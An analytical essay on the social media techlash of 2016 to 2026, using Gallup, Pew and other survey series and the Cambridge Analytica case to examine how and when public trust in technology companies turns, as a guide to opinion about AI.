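# What the social media techlash shows about when public trust in AI turns

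## What the techlash was and how trust is measured

The techlash was a rise in hostility toward large technology companies, especially social media firms, that began in about 2016. Journalists, legislators and part of the public in the United States and Europe turned against companies that many of them had recently admired. People often cite the techlash as a precedent when considering how the public will come to see artificial intelligence (AI), because it is recent and several of the same companies now build AI systems.

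### From the early 2010s to the verdicts of 2026

At the start of the 2010s, Facebook's motto was "move fast and break things" and Google's was "do not be evil". *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) describes an era of widespread "(elite) optimism" about technology. Politicians shared this optimism. *The techlash against Amazon, Facebook and Google*, a January 2018 briefing in The Economist, describes the industry under Barack Obama as a "dazzling national asset".

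The press's indulgence of technology companies ended with the 2016 presidential election. False stories spread widely on social media during the campaign, and that November BuzzFeed published an analysis finding that fake election stories had outperformed real news on Facebook. Hillary Clinton and many commentators blamed Facebook for Donald Trump's victory. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher, interviewed leading technology journalists and senior public relations executives about the period. She writes in Techdirt's *Donald Trump Caused The Techlash* that all of them, one way or another, named Trump's election as the story that formed the techlash. They were dating the change in news coverage, which they knew at first hand, and readers may not have changed their minds at the same time.

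The criticism reached Congress in the autumn of 2017, when executives from Facebook, Google and Twitter appeared at three hearings in one week to explain why they had not stopped a Russian campaign to manipulate American voters. At the second hearing, Senator Dianne Feinstein told them, "I don't think you get it," according to Nusca (2017) in *‘We are not going to go away.’*. The last hearing, before the House Intelligence Committee, was later the same day. Feinstein also called the Russian effort "the start of cyberwarfare", according to Hendry in *Facebook, Twitter, Google to testify on Russia before House Intelligence Committee*.

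In March 2018 The New York Times and The Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling firm, had harvested information from millions of Facebook users without their knowledge, in order to target advertisements for Trump's 2016 campaign. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before the Senate in April, and the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May.

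The next large scandal came in September 2021, when The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving. Some of the articles covered Facebook's own research on how Instagram affected teenage girls, and from then on complaints about social media focused increasingly on children. In October 2023, dozens of US states sued Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company.

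Two juries found against Meta in March 2026, a day apart. In New Mexico, the jury decided that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in the harm to her. It awarded $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. US law shields platforms from responsibility for what their users post, so her lawyers built the case on design features such as endless feeds. Meta appealed in July, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports, and both companies intend to keep fighting.

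### The word

The word "techlash" is older than most of these events. Oxford Languages' *Word of the Year 2018* (2018) traces it to the title of a November 2013 article in The Economist, *The coming tech-lash* (Wooldridge, 2013), which predicted that 2014 would bring a "peasants' revolt against the sovereigns of cyberspace". The grievances Wooldridge listed were the ones people then held against bankers. The technology rich threw absurd weddings, avoided tax, hired lobbyists and employed few people (Google was worth about six times as much as General Motors, with around a fifth of the workers), and their companies had handed data to the National Security Agency. Occupy Wall Street's protesters had spared them so far, but Wooldridge thought that was about to change.

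Wooldridge's article doesn't discuss false news, elections or teenagers. He got the direction right but the year and the main triggers wrong, which is a reason for caution about predictions of which event will turn people against AI. The word "techlash" also took time to catch on. *Expect a Public Backlash Against the Uber-Rich Tech Elite* (Tennant, 2014) introduced Wooldridge's forecast as one that readers might well have missed.

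By January 2018 The Economist was using "techlash" as a single word, for a different list of complaints: that the companies were too big, anti-competitive, addictive and destructive to democracy. Responding to that week's issue, Naughton (2018), in *The ‘techlash’ goes mainstream*, wondered what had taken the magazine so long. Later that year Oxford shortlisted "techlash" for word of the year (it lost to "toxic"), and the Financial Times included it in its own list. Oxford took the word's spread as a sign that the issue was at the forefront of public consciousness. That inference is generous, because dictionaries mostly track what people write, and journalists write far more than the rest of the public.

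The dictionaries also disagree about the target. Oxford defines the techlash as a reaction to the growing power of large technology companies, whereas Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2018) calls it a backlash "against technology". An isolated use from 2000 in Advertising Age, glossed as dislike or distrust "of all digital things", is closer to Cambridge's sense (O'Toole 2019, *techlash*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list). The difference matters for polling because someone who loves their smartphone but wants Google broken up will give a warmer answer about "technology" than about Google. Below, "techlash" means hostility to the companies.

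### Five things that "losing trust" can mean

A retired teacher might open Facebook every morning for local news and pictures of her grandchildren, which is *use*. She doesn't expect the company to handle her data properly, so she has little *trust* in it, trust being the expectation that a company or technology will act well or work as promised. Her overall view of Facebook is still mildly positive because it keeps her family together, so she counts towards its *favourability*, the share of people who report a positive view. She worries about what the site may be doing to her granddaughter, which is *concern*. When she votes, she thinks about prices and health care rather than Facebook, so the issue has low *salience*, meaning that it matters little to her beside other issues. These five answers are consistent, but a headline based on only one of them could give a misleading picture of her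 views.

Some people use social media regularly without trusting the companies that run it. Gallup and Knight Foundation's *Techlash?* reports a survey of 1,628 US adults from December 2019. Among those who got news from Facebook every day, 34% did not trust social media companies at all to make the right decisions about what people may post, compared with 52% of those who never used it for news. Trust and use were therefore related, but only loosely. Gallup and Knight suggest that people may stay because there are few similar services to move to. Habit or having friends on the platform could also keep them there, and the survey cannot separate these explanations.

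Low trust in a company does not necessarily mean people want the government to step in, either. In the same survey, 84% trusted social media companies not much or not at all on content, but 55% still preferred that the companies make the rules rather than the government. Similarly, 77% thought the big technology firms had too much power, while the public split 50 to 49 on breaking them up.

Concern is probably the easiest of the five to overread. Three quarters of respondents (74%) were very concerned about misinformation online, but nobody asked them to give anything up for it, or to rank it against other worries. A further 59% said that politicians paid too little attention to technology issues, which sounds like salience and isn't quite, since a person can think that about a dozen subjects and vote on none of them. To measure salience a pollster has to make issues compete, for example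 by asking which problem facing the country matters most. (Of the eight worries that Gallup and Knight listed, the one that fewest people felt strongly was workers losing their jobs to technology and AI, at 30%.)

### Reading a poll trend

A poll trend comes from asking fresh samples of the same population the same question, in the same way, over several years. It can show that opinion moved, by how much and roughly when, but not why. Gallup, for instance, found that 30% of Facebook users were very concerned about invasion of their privacy in 2011 and 43% in April 2018, a few weeks after the Cambridge Analytica reports. These two polls can't show whether the scandal caused the 13-point rise, because they were seven years apart and the whole rise could have happened before the reports.

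Poll results also vary by chance. The Gallup and Knight survey had a margin of error of 3 percentage points either way at the usual 95% level, meaning that if Gallup drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would land within 3 points of the figure for the whole population. The margin for the difference between two such polls is the square root of 3² + 3², or about 4.2 points, so a three-point drop from one year to the next may be due to chance. Gallup recorded a fall in positive ratings of the internet industry from 60% in 2015 to 43% in 2019, which is far too large to be due to chance. For a subgroup a quarter the size of the sample, the margin roughly doubles, so figures like the 34% above are approximate.

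A fall in the technology industry's rating may also reflect a worsening view of business in general. The *excess change* corrects for this by subtracting the average change across all the industries in the poll from the change in one industry's rating. If technology fell ten points while the average industry fell four, the excess change would be minus six.

Poll results also depend on how a question is worded, including whether it offers a middle answer. Gallup and Knight asked whether companies like Google and Facebook are technology companies or media companies. When "both" was an option, 63% chose it, 19% chose media and 18% chose technology. In a follow-up on the web questionnaire, they asked the people who chose "both" which way they leaned. With those answers included, the split was 62% media to 36% technology.

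Most of the survey's questions about the companies' effect on society used a five-point scale. Asked whether the big internet companies create more problems than they solve, 47% of respondents chose the negative side, 15% the positive side and 36% the midpoint. Both "three to one negative" and "fewer than half negative" are fair descriptions of this result. But a difference between the 47% and the result of a poll that had no midpoint does not by itself show that opinion changed.

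The remaining difficulty is who answers. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* defines a probability-based panel as one that recruits by drawing home addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers most of the population, so that the chance of selecting each one is known. Gallup recruits its panel this way. People join opt-in panels themselves, usually by signing up on a website for small rewards, so no one can work out what chance a given person had of being included. Pollsters weight opt-in samples to match the population by age, sex, education and so on, but weighting cannot correct for traits they have not measured, such as being the kind of person who fills in surveys online for money.

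Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) compared three panels of each type by giving 29,937 US adults the same questionnaire, and reached the conclusion in its title. A series of opt-in surveys can still track change if its bias stays constant, but researchers can seldom check this.

A newer worry is that AI programs now fill in online surveys. The political scientist Sean Westwood warned in 2025 of a potential existential threat to this kind of research. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that the warnings overstate the case and treat distinct risks as one, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a separate study that found no such infiltration yet. Both research teams include people with ties to Prolific, a company that supplies online survey respondents, so they have some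 interest in the answer. If the problem grows, it should reach opt-in panels, which any person or AI program can apply to join, before panels that recruit by post.

### When opinion has turned

A *turn* is a lasting change in the balance of opinion, not a dip that recovers. To identify one, an analyst needs several readings before and after the change, and has to say which measure turned, because coverage, favourability, trust and use can move separately. Commentators are a poor guide to when a turn happened. In December 2013 Salon (2013) described veterans of the Well, an online community older than the web, quarrelling over what Silicon Valley had become, and wrote that "unity had disintegrated." These were early adopters, and Gallup's rating of the internet industry reached its high two years later.

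The social media case raises four questions. Which events, or *triggers*, moved opinion, and which only seem to have done so in hindsight? How long was the *lag* between a trigger and a measurable change in coverage, opinion or law? Did *opinion leaders* (politicians, journalists, experts and industry insiders) move the public by giving it *cues*, signals that people use to form a view on something they know little about, or did they follow the public? What regulation resulted?

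In the United States, negative views of AI already outnumber positive ones in every major probability survey. The same four questions, applied to AI, are therefore about a change that has already begun. It is still unclear, among other things, when dislike starts to affect how people vote, what they use and which laws pass.

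## Polls on technology companies and social media, 2001 to 2026

Gallup and Pew Research Center each asked Americans the same question about technology companies before and after 2016. Gallup has asked about the internet industry every August since 2001, and Pew asked about technology companies in 2015 and 2019. Favourable answers fell sharply in both polls. The Gallup series is long enough to show when they fell and how much of the fall was specific to internet companies.

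### The two questions

Gallup's *Work and Education* (2024) gives the question wording and every yearly result up to 2024. Interviewers telephone a random sample of about 1,000 adults, read out a list of business sectors and ask whether their overall view of each is very positive, somewhat positive, neutral, somewhat negative or very negative. A sector's rating is the share who choose either positive answer. Interviewers ask only half the sample about each sector, so the margin of error is 6 points for a single year's rating. For the difference between two years it is about 8.5 points, so a change of four or five points from one August to the next means little by itself.

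| Year | Internet industry, % positive | Internet industry, % negative | Computer industry, % positive | Average of all sectors, % positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–05 average | 46 | 22 | 63 | – |
| 2006–14 average | 52 | 20 | 64 | – |
| 2015 | 60 | 16 | 69 | about 43 |
| 2016 | 53 | 24 | 66 | about 43 |
| 2017 | 59 | 18 | 75 | 49 |
| 2018 | 45 | 27 | 60 | 43 |
| 2019 | 43 | 30 | 61 | 45 |
| 2020 | 49 | 27 | 56 | 45 |
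| 2021 | 35 | 40 | 51 | 39 |
| 2022 | 36 | 38 | 50 | 36 |
| 2023 | 36 | 37 | 53 | under 40 |
| 2024 | 36 | 40 | 52 | 37 |
| 2025 | 36 to 43 | – | 59 | 38 |

The range for 2025 is an inference. Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings* reports that 19 of the 25 sectors in that year's poll, including the internet industry, had ratings between 29% and 43%. The internet industry wasn't among the three sectors that hit or matched record lows, so its rating must have been above its 2021 low of 35%.

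Pew Research Center asks whether each of several institutions has a positive or negative effect on the way things are going in the United States. Its *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies’ impact* reports that the positive share for technology companies fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019, while the negative share rose from 17% to 33%. Gallup found a similar rise in negative views of the internet industry, from 16% to 30%, over the same four years.

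Even after that fall, technology companies were among the better-regarded institutions on Pew's list. Churches and religious organisations had positive ratings from 52% of people and banks from 39%, while more people rated large corporations and the news media negatively than positively. Technology companies had lost 21 points and gone from an exceptional position to a fairly ordinary one, but in 2019 positive views of them still exceeded negative views by 17 points.

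### Why 2015 is a misleading starting point

Both of these declines start in 2015, when the internet industry's rating reached its highest point in the series after jumping from 49% to 60% in twelve months. Gallup's *Internet Industry Nets Record Positive Rating* finds "no obvious reason" for the jump, but attributes the slower rise before it to older people warming to the industry as they became familiar with it. It also notes that "internet industry" may mean different things to different people, because the question never defined it.

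Some of the jump was probably sampling error. With a margin of error of 6 points, an unusually high result tends to have lower ones on either side even if nobody changes their mind, and the neighbouring years were 49% and 53%. The seven polls from 2011 to 2017 average 55%, which is a better estimate of the industry's rating before it fell.

The size of the drop in the early years of the techlash depends a good deal on the baseline. The 2019 rating of 43% was 17 points below the 2015 figure, 9 below the 2006–14 average, and 3 below the 2001–05 average, and it was identical to the 2002 rating. Measured from 2015, the rating had collapsed by 2019, but the longer record from 2001 shows that the industry had lost little more than the goodwill it gained after the dot-com years.

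The public was more negative about internet companies in 2019 than in 2002, although 43% were positive and 26% were neutral in both years. The negative share rose nine points, from 21% to 30%, and the share with no opinion fell by the same amount, from 10% to 1%. People who had never thought much about these companies had presumably formed a view of them.

By 2024 the rating was 36%, and whether it had declined no longer depended on the baseline. It was 24 points below 2015, 16 below 2006–14 and 10 below 2001–05.

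The year 2017 is a poor baseline too, because ratings were unusually high. The average across all sectors was a record 49%, and the computer industry's 75% was the highest in its history. The Washington Times (2022) correctly quoted Gallup's observation that the computer and internet industries had declined more than any other sector since 2017, but the computer industry also had further to fall. Pew's published comparison has no reading before 2015, so some of its 21-point decline may also be a return to normal after an unusually good year.

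### Two falls, in 2018 and 2021

Nearly all of the change in the ratings since 2016 came in two drops, each between one poll and the next. The ratings were about 55% up to 2017, about 46% from 2018 to 2020, and about 36% from 2021 to 2024.

The internet industry's rating did not fall relative to other sectors in the first year after Donald Trump's election, the event from which technology journalists date the techlash. It rose from 53% in the summer of 2016 to 59% in August 2017. Most other sectors rose too, from an average of about 43% to 49%, so the excess change was roughly zero.

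In August 2018 the internet industry's rating was 45%. Gallup thought the drop might reflect bad publicity over users' privacy and the flow of news online, and noted that part of it only reversed a spike in 2017. The average sector lost 6 points that year and the internet industry lost 14, an excess change of minus 8. The congressional hearings on Russian interference and the Cambridge Analytica reports both fell in the twelve months between the polls, so an annual poll cannot show how much of the loss was due to each. The computer industry, whose products had little to do with either affair, also fell 15 points, for an excess change of minus 9. Either people did not distinguish between the two industries, or both had unusually high ratings in 2017.

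Positive ratings of the internet industry recovered a little in the first summer of the pandemic, to 49%, then fell by 14 points again, to a new low of 35% in August 2021. That was the first year in which more people viewed the industry negatively (40%) than positively, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in every poll from then to 2024. Favourability therefore turned in 2021 rather than in 2018, when it had dropped but more people still viewed the industry positively (45%) than negatively (27%).

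So the public's overall view lagged well behind press coverage. The first clear loss of favourability appeared about 21 months after the 2016 election, and net favourability turned negative almost five years after it. The 2021 fall may have had little to do with the complaints of 2016 to 2018, since ratings of most other industries fell in the same year.

### A worked example: who drove the fall of 2021?

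Gallup's *Image Ratings of Several U.S. Industries Tumble* reports the results for 2020 and 2021 separately for Republicans and Democrats, counting independents with the party they lean towards. The internet industry's rating fell more among Democrats when measured as excess change, although the raw fall was larger among Republicans (18 points, compared with 8 among Democrats).

| Group | Internet industry, 2020 to 2021 | Change | Average sector, 2020 to 2021 | Change | Excess change |
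|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49 to 35 | −14 | 45 to 39 | −6 | −8 |
| Republicans | 46 to 28 | −18 | 48 to 32 | −16 | −2 |
| Democrats | 50 to 42 | −8 | 42 to 46 | +4 | −12 |

Republicans' ratings of nearly every industry fell in 2021, including drops of 26 points for oil and gas, 25 for electric and gas utilities, and 24 for groceries. Their party had just lost the White House, and people usually rate industries lower when the other party holds the presidency, but Gallup had never recorded so steep a drop for either party. Gallup suggested that some companies' public stands on racial justice and voting rights had also played a part. The internet industry's 18-point fall among Republicans was only 2 points more than any industry could expect from them that year.

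Democrats, by contrast, rated sectors 4 points higher on average with Joe Biden in office, but their rating of the internet industry fell from 50% to 42%. Healthcare was the only other sector that lost as many as 8 points among them.

Democrats stopped favoring the internet industry over other sectors between 2020 and 2021. In 2020 they rated it 8 points above their average for all sectors, while Republicans rated it 2 points below theirs. In 2021 both parties rated it 4 points below their averages.

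The 4-point rise in the Democratic average comes partly from a 20-point jump in their rating of the federal government, which is expected after an inauguration and has nothing to do with business. Without the government and the internet industry, the average rises about 3 points, so the excess change among Democrats is still around minus 11. Sampling error is a more serious problem. Each sector's rating comes from about 500 people, so each party's comes from perhaps 250 at most, and the margin of error on a party's year-to-year change is around 12 points. The Democrats' excess change is about as large as chance could produce, and the Republicans' is indistinguishable from zero. I think it more likely that Democrats drove the decline specific to the internet industry, but the evidence is one pair of polls.

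Gallup also asks each June how much confidence people have in large technology companies. TheBlaze's *Gallup poll shows decline in Republicans' confidence in Big Tech, big business*, an article in a conservative outlet, reports that the share of Republicans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence fell from 35% to 17% in the year to 2021, while the share with little or none doubled from 23% to 46%. Among all adults, confidence fell only from 32% to 29%, so if both figures are right, confidence among everyone else must have held steady or risen slightly. Democrats in 2021 therefore seem to have liked internet companies less without losing confidence in large technology companies, while Republicans' views of both worsened. Some of that difference may come from the wording, since "the internet industry" and "large technology companies" do not bring the same firms to mind.

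### Computers kept their good name

The computer industry's ratings are the clearest sign that the techlash was never a reaction against technology in general. In August 2025, Gallup found that 59% of Americans viewed the industry positively, one point behind farming and far above the 38% average for all sectors. Restaurants were the only other sector that a majority viewed positively. The industry averaged 62% from 2001 to 2010, so after a bad stretch around 2021 and 2022, its rating had recovered to within a few points of its level before smartphones were common.

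The computer industry was already rated higher than the internet industry before the techlash. The gap was 17 points in 2001–05, narrowed to 9 by 2015, and was back up to 16 in 2024. Internet companies had lost most of the ground they had gained on computer companies.

The 2021 party figures also show ratings of the two industries diverging over a single year. Among Democrats, the internet industry's rating fell by 8 points while the computer industry's rose by 9, from 56% to 65%.

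Respondents may have come to understand Pew's term "technology companies" differently. Pew's figure was 71% in 2015, close to the computer industry's 69%, but its 50% in 2019 lay between the computer industry's 61% and the internet industry's 43%. One explanation is that people thought of device makers in 2015, and by 2019 more of them thought of Facebook. The polls cannot confirm this because neither pollster asked people which companies they had in mind.

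### What people held against the companies

The survey that Gallup and Knight Foundation ran in December 2019 reveals more about people's reasons than ratings do, because it made them choose between opposite descriptions of the companies' effect on society. Respondents were most critical of the companies' effect on unity, with 60% saying the companies did more to divide society than to unite it and 11% saying the reverse. By 48% to 19%, they thought the companies let powerful interests control society rather than give people the power to change it. By 47% to 19%, they thought the companies left people misinformed rather than informed about the news.

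People were close to evenly divided only on democratic participation, with 33% answering that the companies hinder it, 28% that they help and 38% in the middle. This is a little surprising, given how much of the criticism since 2016 had been about elections.

A few months earlier, in August 2019, 46% of Americans viewed Google, Facebook and Amazon positively when Gallup named them, and 33% viewed them negatively. So on balance the public liked the companies but thought they harmed society. These answers are compatible if people judge a company by what it does for them and its effect on society by what they hear about other people.

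The complaints differed by party. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say the companies create more problems than they solve (58% against 41%). Democrats were far more likely to be very concerned about foreign interference in elections (80% against 23%) and about hate speech and online abuse (76% against 38%). Majorities of both parties were very concerned about privacy (65% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans), and about half of each party was very concerned about the companies' size and power. Pew Research Center had found in 2018 that 72% of Americans thought social media sites probably suppressed political views the sites disliked. In the same year, 55% thought technology companies had too much power and influence.

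Critics of technology companies have different grievances, but they share concerns about power and privacy. That helps explain how dislike of the companies could become widespread without broad agreement on a remedy.

Gallup and Knight Foundation also found that opinion of the companies was related to opinion of the news media. Of people who rated the media negatively, 70% thought internet companies divide society, compared with 52% of those who rated the media positively and 48% of those who were neutral. General distrust of institutions would produce this pattern. It also suggests that critical reporting may not be the main source of the hostility, since one might otherwise expect the people who trust reporters to be the most hostile, but it does not rule out an influence from coverage.

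### Confidence from 2020 to 2026

The most recent long series measures confidence. Each June, Gallup asks people whether they have a great deal of confidence, quite a lot, some, or very little in each of a list of institutions, which has included large technology companies since 2020. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) reports that the share answering "a great deal" or "quite a lot" for these companies was 32% in 2020, then 29%, 26%, 26%, 27% and 24% in the next five years, and 20% in June 2026. Another 38% chose "some" in 2026, and 41% had very little confidence or volunteered that they had none.

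Much of this is part of a wider decline. Saad (2026), in *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*, notes that average confidence across institutions has been below 30% for five years in a row. Between 2020 and 2026, the 15 other institutions on the list since 2020 lost about 9 points on average, and technology companies lost 12, only about 3 points more. Since 2024, however, the other institutions have lost a point or so, while technology companies have lost 7, which is more than chance would usually produce. Confidence in large technology companies is now falling for reasons specific to them, at a time when the news about them is largely about AI.

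The party pattern has also reversed since 2021. In June 2026, 29% of Republicans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, compared with 19% of independents and 13% of Democrats. Trump's return to the presidency must explain part of this, since Republicans' average rating of all industries rose by 9 points in 2025 and Democrats' fell by 6. Neither party has been consistently more hostile to these companies, though a poll from a single year can make it look as if one has.

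The age gap in distrust of technology companies seems to have reversed. In December 2019, 56% of adults aged 55 and over thought internet companies created more problems than they solved, compared with 37% of adults under 35. In 2026, 56% of adults under 35 had very little confidence in large technology companies, compared with 27% of those aged 55 and over. The questions differ, so this is weaker evidence than a change in answers to the same question, but wording alone probably doesn't explain a 19-point gap in one direction and a 29-point gap in the other.

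Pew's latest poll measured confidence in technology company leaders rather than in the companies. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that 33% of US adults had confidence in these leaders to act in the public's interest in November 2026, a lower share than for any other group in the survey. A local news report, *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), gives the breakdown: 4% had a great deal of confidence and 29% a fair amount. The gap between Pew's 33% and Gallup's 20% probably comes from the answer options. Someone with moderate confidence can choose "a fair amount" in Pew's poll, which counts as confident, but would choose "some" in Gallup's, which does not.

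Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that, when asked to choose, 52% of voters in 2026 considered big technology companies a greater threat to the country's future than big government, while 47% chose big government. In 2019 the figures were 35% and 58%. Trump was president in both years, so a change in the party in power cannot explain the reversal. Fox's article discusses the result alongside AI companies' stock market plans and their rush to build data centres, but voters who chose big technology companies could have been thinking of social media or AI.

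Polls from groups with a stake in the answer agree on the direction of public opinion. *Big Tech is a Big No in the Battleground* (Boudreau, 2026), a report for the progressive polling group Navigator Research, finds that social media and AI companies are unpopular with supporters of both parties in politically competitive areas. The messages about technology companies that worried people most were about harm to children and products that cost them money. Navigator tests messages for political use, so these are the arguments that work best on people who have just heard them, and they may not be the ones people would raise themselves.

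Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) covers a July 2026 YouGov poll of 1,275 adults and quotes Harry Godfrey, director of the Little Tech Association, a new group that represents small technology firms and wants checks on large ones. Godfrey interpreted the results as showing that Americans "love what technology can do" but are uneasy about how much power a few giants hold over it. That reading serves his group's interests, but it fits the split between the computer and internet industries in Gallup's ratings, which were not designed to help small firms.

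### Outside the United States

The long yearly series above are all American, and the international evidence is much thinner. The public relations firm Edelman surveys trust in many countries each year for its Trust Barometer. Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, reports that trust in technology companies fell by 3 points worldwide going into 2026, and that China was among the few countries where it rose. A single year's change of that size could easily reverse, and a few large drops can pull down a worldwide average. The decline suggests that American party politics is not the only cause of the recent loss of trust, but it doesn't show whether people in other countries turned against these companies in 2018 or 2021, as Americans did, or at another time.

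## Opinion and use before and after the main scandals

Yearly polls show two large falls in opinion of internet companies, in 2018 and 2021, but several scandals can occur between one poll and the next. Measurements taken close to a single event are better evidence of what changed people's minds. Commentators usually name five possible causes: Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance (2013), Russian interference in the 2016 election (which came before Congress in 2017), Cambridge Analytica (2018), the documents that Frances Haugen copied from Facebook (2021), and evidence of harm to teenagers (from 2023). The evidence on Cambridge Analytica is unusually rich, partly because Meta's own measurements of the scandal came out in court seven years later.

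### Snowden and Russian interference

Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave reporters documents describing how the agency collected data from companies including Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The Guardian and The Washington Post began publishing them in June 2013, and the companies denied giving the agency direct access to their servers.

Polls spanning those years show no lasting loss of trust in the companies. The Ponemon Institute, a research group, has asked Americans since 2011 whether Facebook is committed to protecting the privacy of their personal information. The Mercury News's *Survey finds public trust in Facebook plummeted after Cambridge Analytical scandal* reports that 67% thought so in 2011 and 79% in 2017. Gallup's rating of the internet industry reached its record high two years after the disclosures. People may have blamed the government for the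 spying more than they blamed the firms whose data it took.

The effect of the Russian story on public opinion is harder to isolate, because the story broke between the same two yearly Gallup polls as Cambridge Analytica. Facebook disclosed in September 2017 that Russian accounts had bought political advertisements. By December 2019, Gallup and Knight Foundation found 53% of Americans very concerned about foreign interference online, but one poll cannot show whether concern had risen. The wide party gap on this question suggests that people's views depended heavily on what they thought of the 2016 result. Even so, 80% of Americans wanted the government to play a major role in dealing with foreign interference, compared with 70% for data privacy.

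### What Cambridge Analytica revealed

Before 2015, an app on Facebook could collect data about the friends of anyone who installed it. *FTC’s Meta monopolization suit aims to succeed where DOJ failed* (May and Swift, 2025) describes how one developer used this policy to obtain data on about 87 million users through a personality quiz that fewer than 300,000 people downloaded. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica. Facebook found out in 2015 but did not tell the affected users, who learned of it in March 2018 from the press. The main source for the press reports was Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee.

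After the story broke, 27% of users told Ponemon that Facebook was committed to protecting their privacy, down 52 points from 2017. The Mercury News reports 28% after Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April. AdNews, which says the Financial Times sponsored the survey of 3,000 US users, dates the 27% to after the testimony. In either case, the testimony made no visible difference to users' confidence in Facebook on privacy.

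Gallup's result was far milder, the 13-point rise since 2011 in the share of Facebook users very concerned about their privacy.

### Why one poll moved 52 points and the other 13

Ponemon asked about trust in one company, whereas Gallup asked about concern. Trust can fall without much change in concern. *'Surprised, Shocked, Worried'* (2022), a small study, showed Facebook users a tool that lists what other websites and apps report to Facebook about them. Most participants (85%) had never heard of the tool. Participants' trust that Facebook would use their information in predictable ways fell, with an effect size of 0.56, which is large by the usual convention. Their general privacy concern was already very high (6.29 out of 7 on one scale) and barely changed (6.35).

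Concern, unlike trust, also applies to the industry as a whole. Gallup asked Google users the same question, which allows a rough test of how much of the rise in concern was specific to Facebook.

| Share very concerned about invasion of privacy | 2011 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook users, about Facebook | 30% | 43% | +13 |
| Google users, about Google | 25% | 35% | +10 |
| People who use both, about Facebook | 29% | 42% | +13 |
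| People who use both, about Google | 21% | 33% | +12 |

Google had no part in the scandal, yet concern about Google rose almost as much as concern about Facebook. The difference between the two rises is 3 points, or 1 point among people who use both services, and either could easily be chance. The comparison isn't clean, because news about Facebook may have made people warier of Google too. Still, most of the 13-point rise Gallup measured cannot be confidently attributed to Cambridge Analytica. Gallup (2018) said only that such incidents "likely contribute" to the growing concern.

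Ponemon's 52-point drop has a different weakness, which is that its starting point seems too high. In August 2016, according to the FTC's *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission’s Post Trial Findings of Fact* (2025), Facebook's own research found that privacy hurt its scores in user surveys more than anything else. An Australian survey from before the scandal, cited by AdNews, found that 62% did not trust Facebook. These results are hard to reconcile with 79% of Americans believing in the company's commitment to privacy in 2017. People who have never thought about a subject tend to agree with a mild statement about it, and many of the 79% were probably doing so. By April 2018 the same statement was about a famous scandal, which other questions in the survey mentioned by name. Ponemon's sample also appears to have been opt-in, while Gallup telephoned people at random.

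Trust did fall, however, and the fall was specific to Facebook. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in late March 2018 found that 41% of Americans trusted Facebook to obey privacy laws, compared with 66% for Amazon and 62% for Google. Meta's internal surveys recorded the largest drop in user sentiment in the company's history. Ponemon's figure exaggerates that drop by an unknown amount, and Gallup did not design its question to measure it.

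The scandal also increased support for regulation, but it affected trust more. The share of Ponemon's respondents who favoured regulating Facebook and other internet platforms to protect privacy rose from 40% to 54%.

### What users did

People posted more than 400,000 tweets with the hashtag #DeleteFacebook in thirty days. DataReportal's *Digital 2018* (2018) looked for signs that they had actually deleted it. Facebook's app fell from 9th to 36th in the US Google Play chart between 6 and 21 March, but was 5th by 25 March. In Britain it fell from 12th to 58th, then recovered to 15th. Download charts don't measure deletions, but by another firm's count Facebook was still the most used app in both countries. By Facebook's own count, its monthly users had grown by more than 4% in each country since January, although some may have logged in only to change their privacy settings.

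MarTech's *Survey* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of social media users from late April 2018, in which 44% had recently changed their privacy settings and 74% still used Facebook daily. In Ponemon's survey, 45% thought the Cambridge Analytica scandal was unlikely to change their use of Facebook, and another 15% said it would have no effect. Capacity Interactive's *Facebook Usage Increased After Cambridge Analytica Scandal* (2018) quotes figures showing 188.6 million US mobile users in April, up 7% from a year earlier, with time spent also rising. However, in November, Vanian's *Facebook Is the Least Trusted Major Tech Company* (2018) reported that daily users in the United States and Canada had stayed at 185 million for a year, perhaps because of privacy worries or because almost everyone who wanted an account already had one.

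Facebook lost $58 billion in market value in a week after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. By July 2018 its shares stood at $217.50. They then fell by a third, to $144.47 in late January 2019 (Fortune, 2019). That fall began four months after Cambridge Analytica and spanned several later scandals. Share prices also reflect expected growth, costs and regulation, so they are a poor gauge of what users thought.

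The best evidence that use fell comes from the analytics firm Mixpanel. *Facebook Usage Falling After Privacy Scandals, Data Suggests* (Hern, 2019) reports Mixpanel's finding that likes, shares, posts and similar actions on Facebook fell by almost 20% in the year or so from April 2018. But the scandal broke in March 2018, so the data Hern cites don't cover the period before it. Activity may have been unusually high that April because so many people were arguing about Facebook. Evidence in the later antitrust trial showed that people were also posting less in public for other reasons.

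In 2019 Meta's own survey researchers tested whether hostility toward the company hurt its business. According to May (2025), in *Big Tech primary beneficiary of targeted ads*, they used five statistical methods and called Cambridge Analytica the "most extreme" shock to sentiment up to that time. They could not detect significant and consistent effects on revenue or on engagement, meaning how often people posted, commented or liked things. The study was a confidential company document, not a peer-reviewed paper, but Meta had every reason to want an accurate answer and had far better data than outsiders such as Mixpanel.

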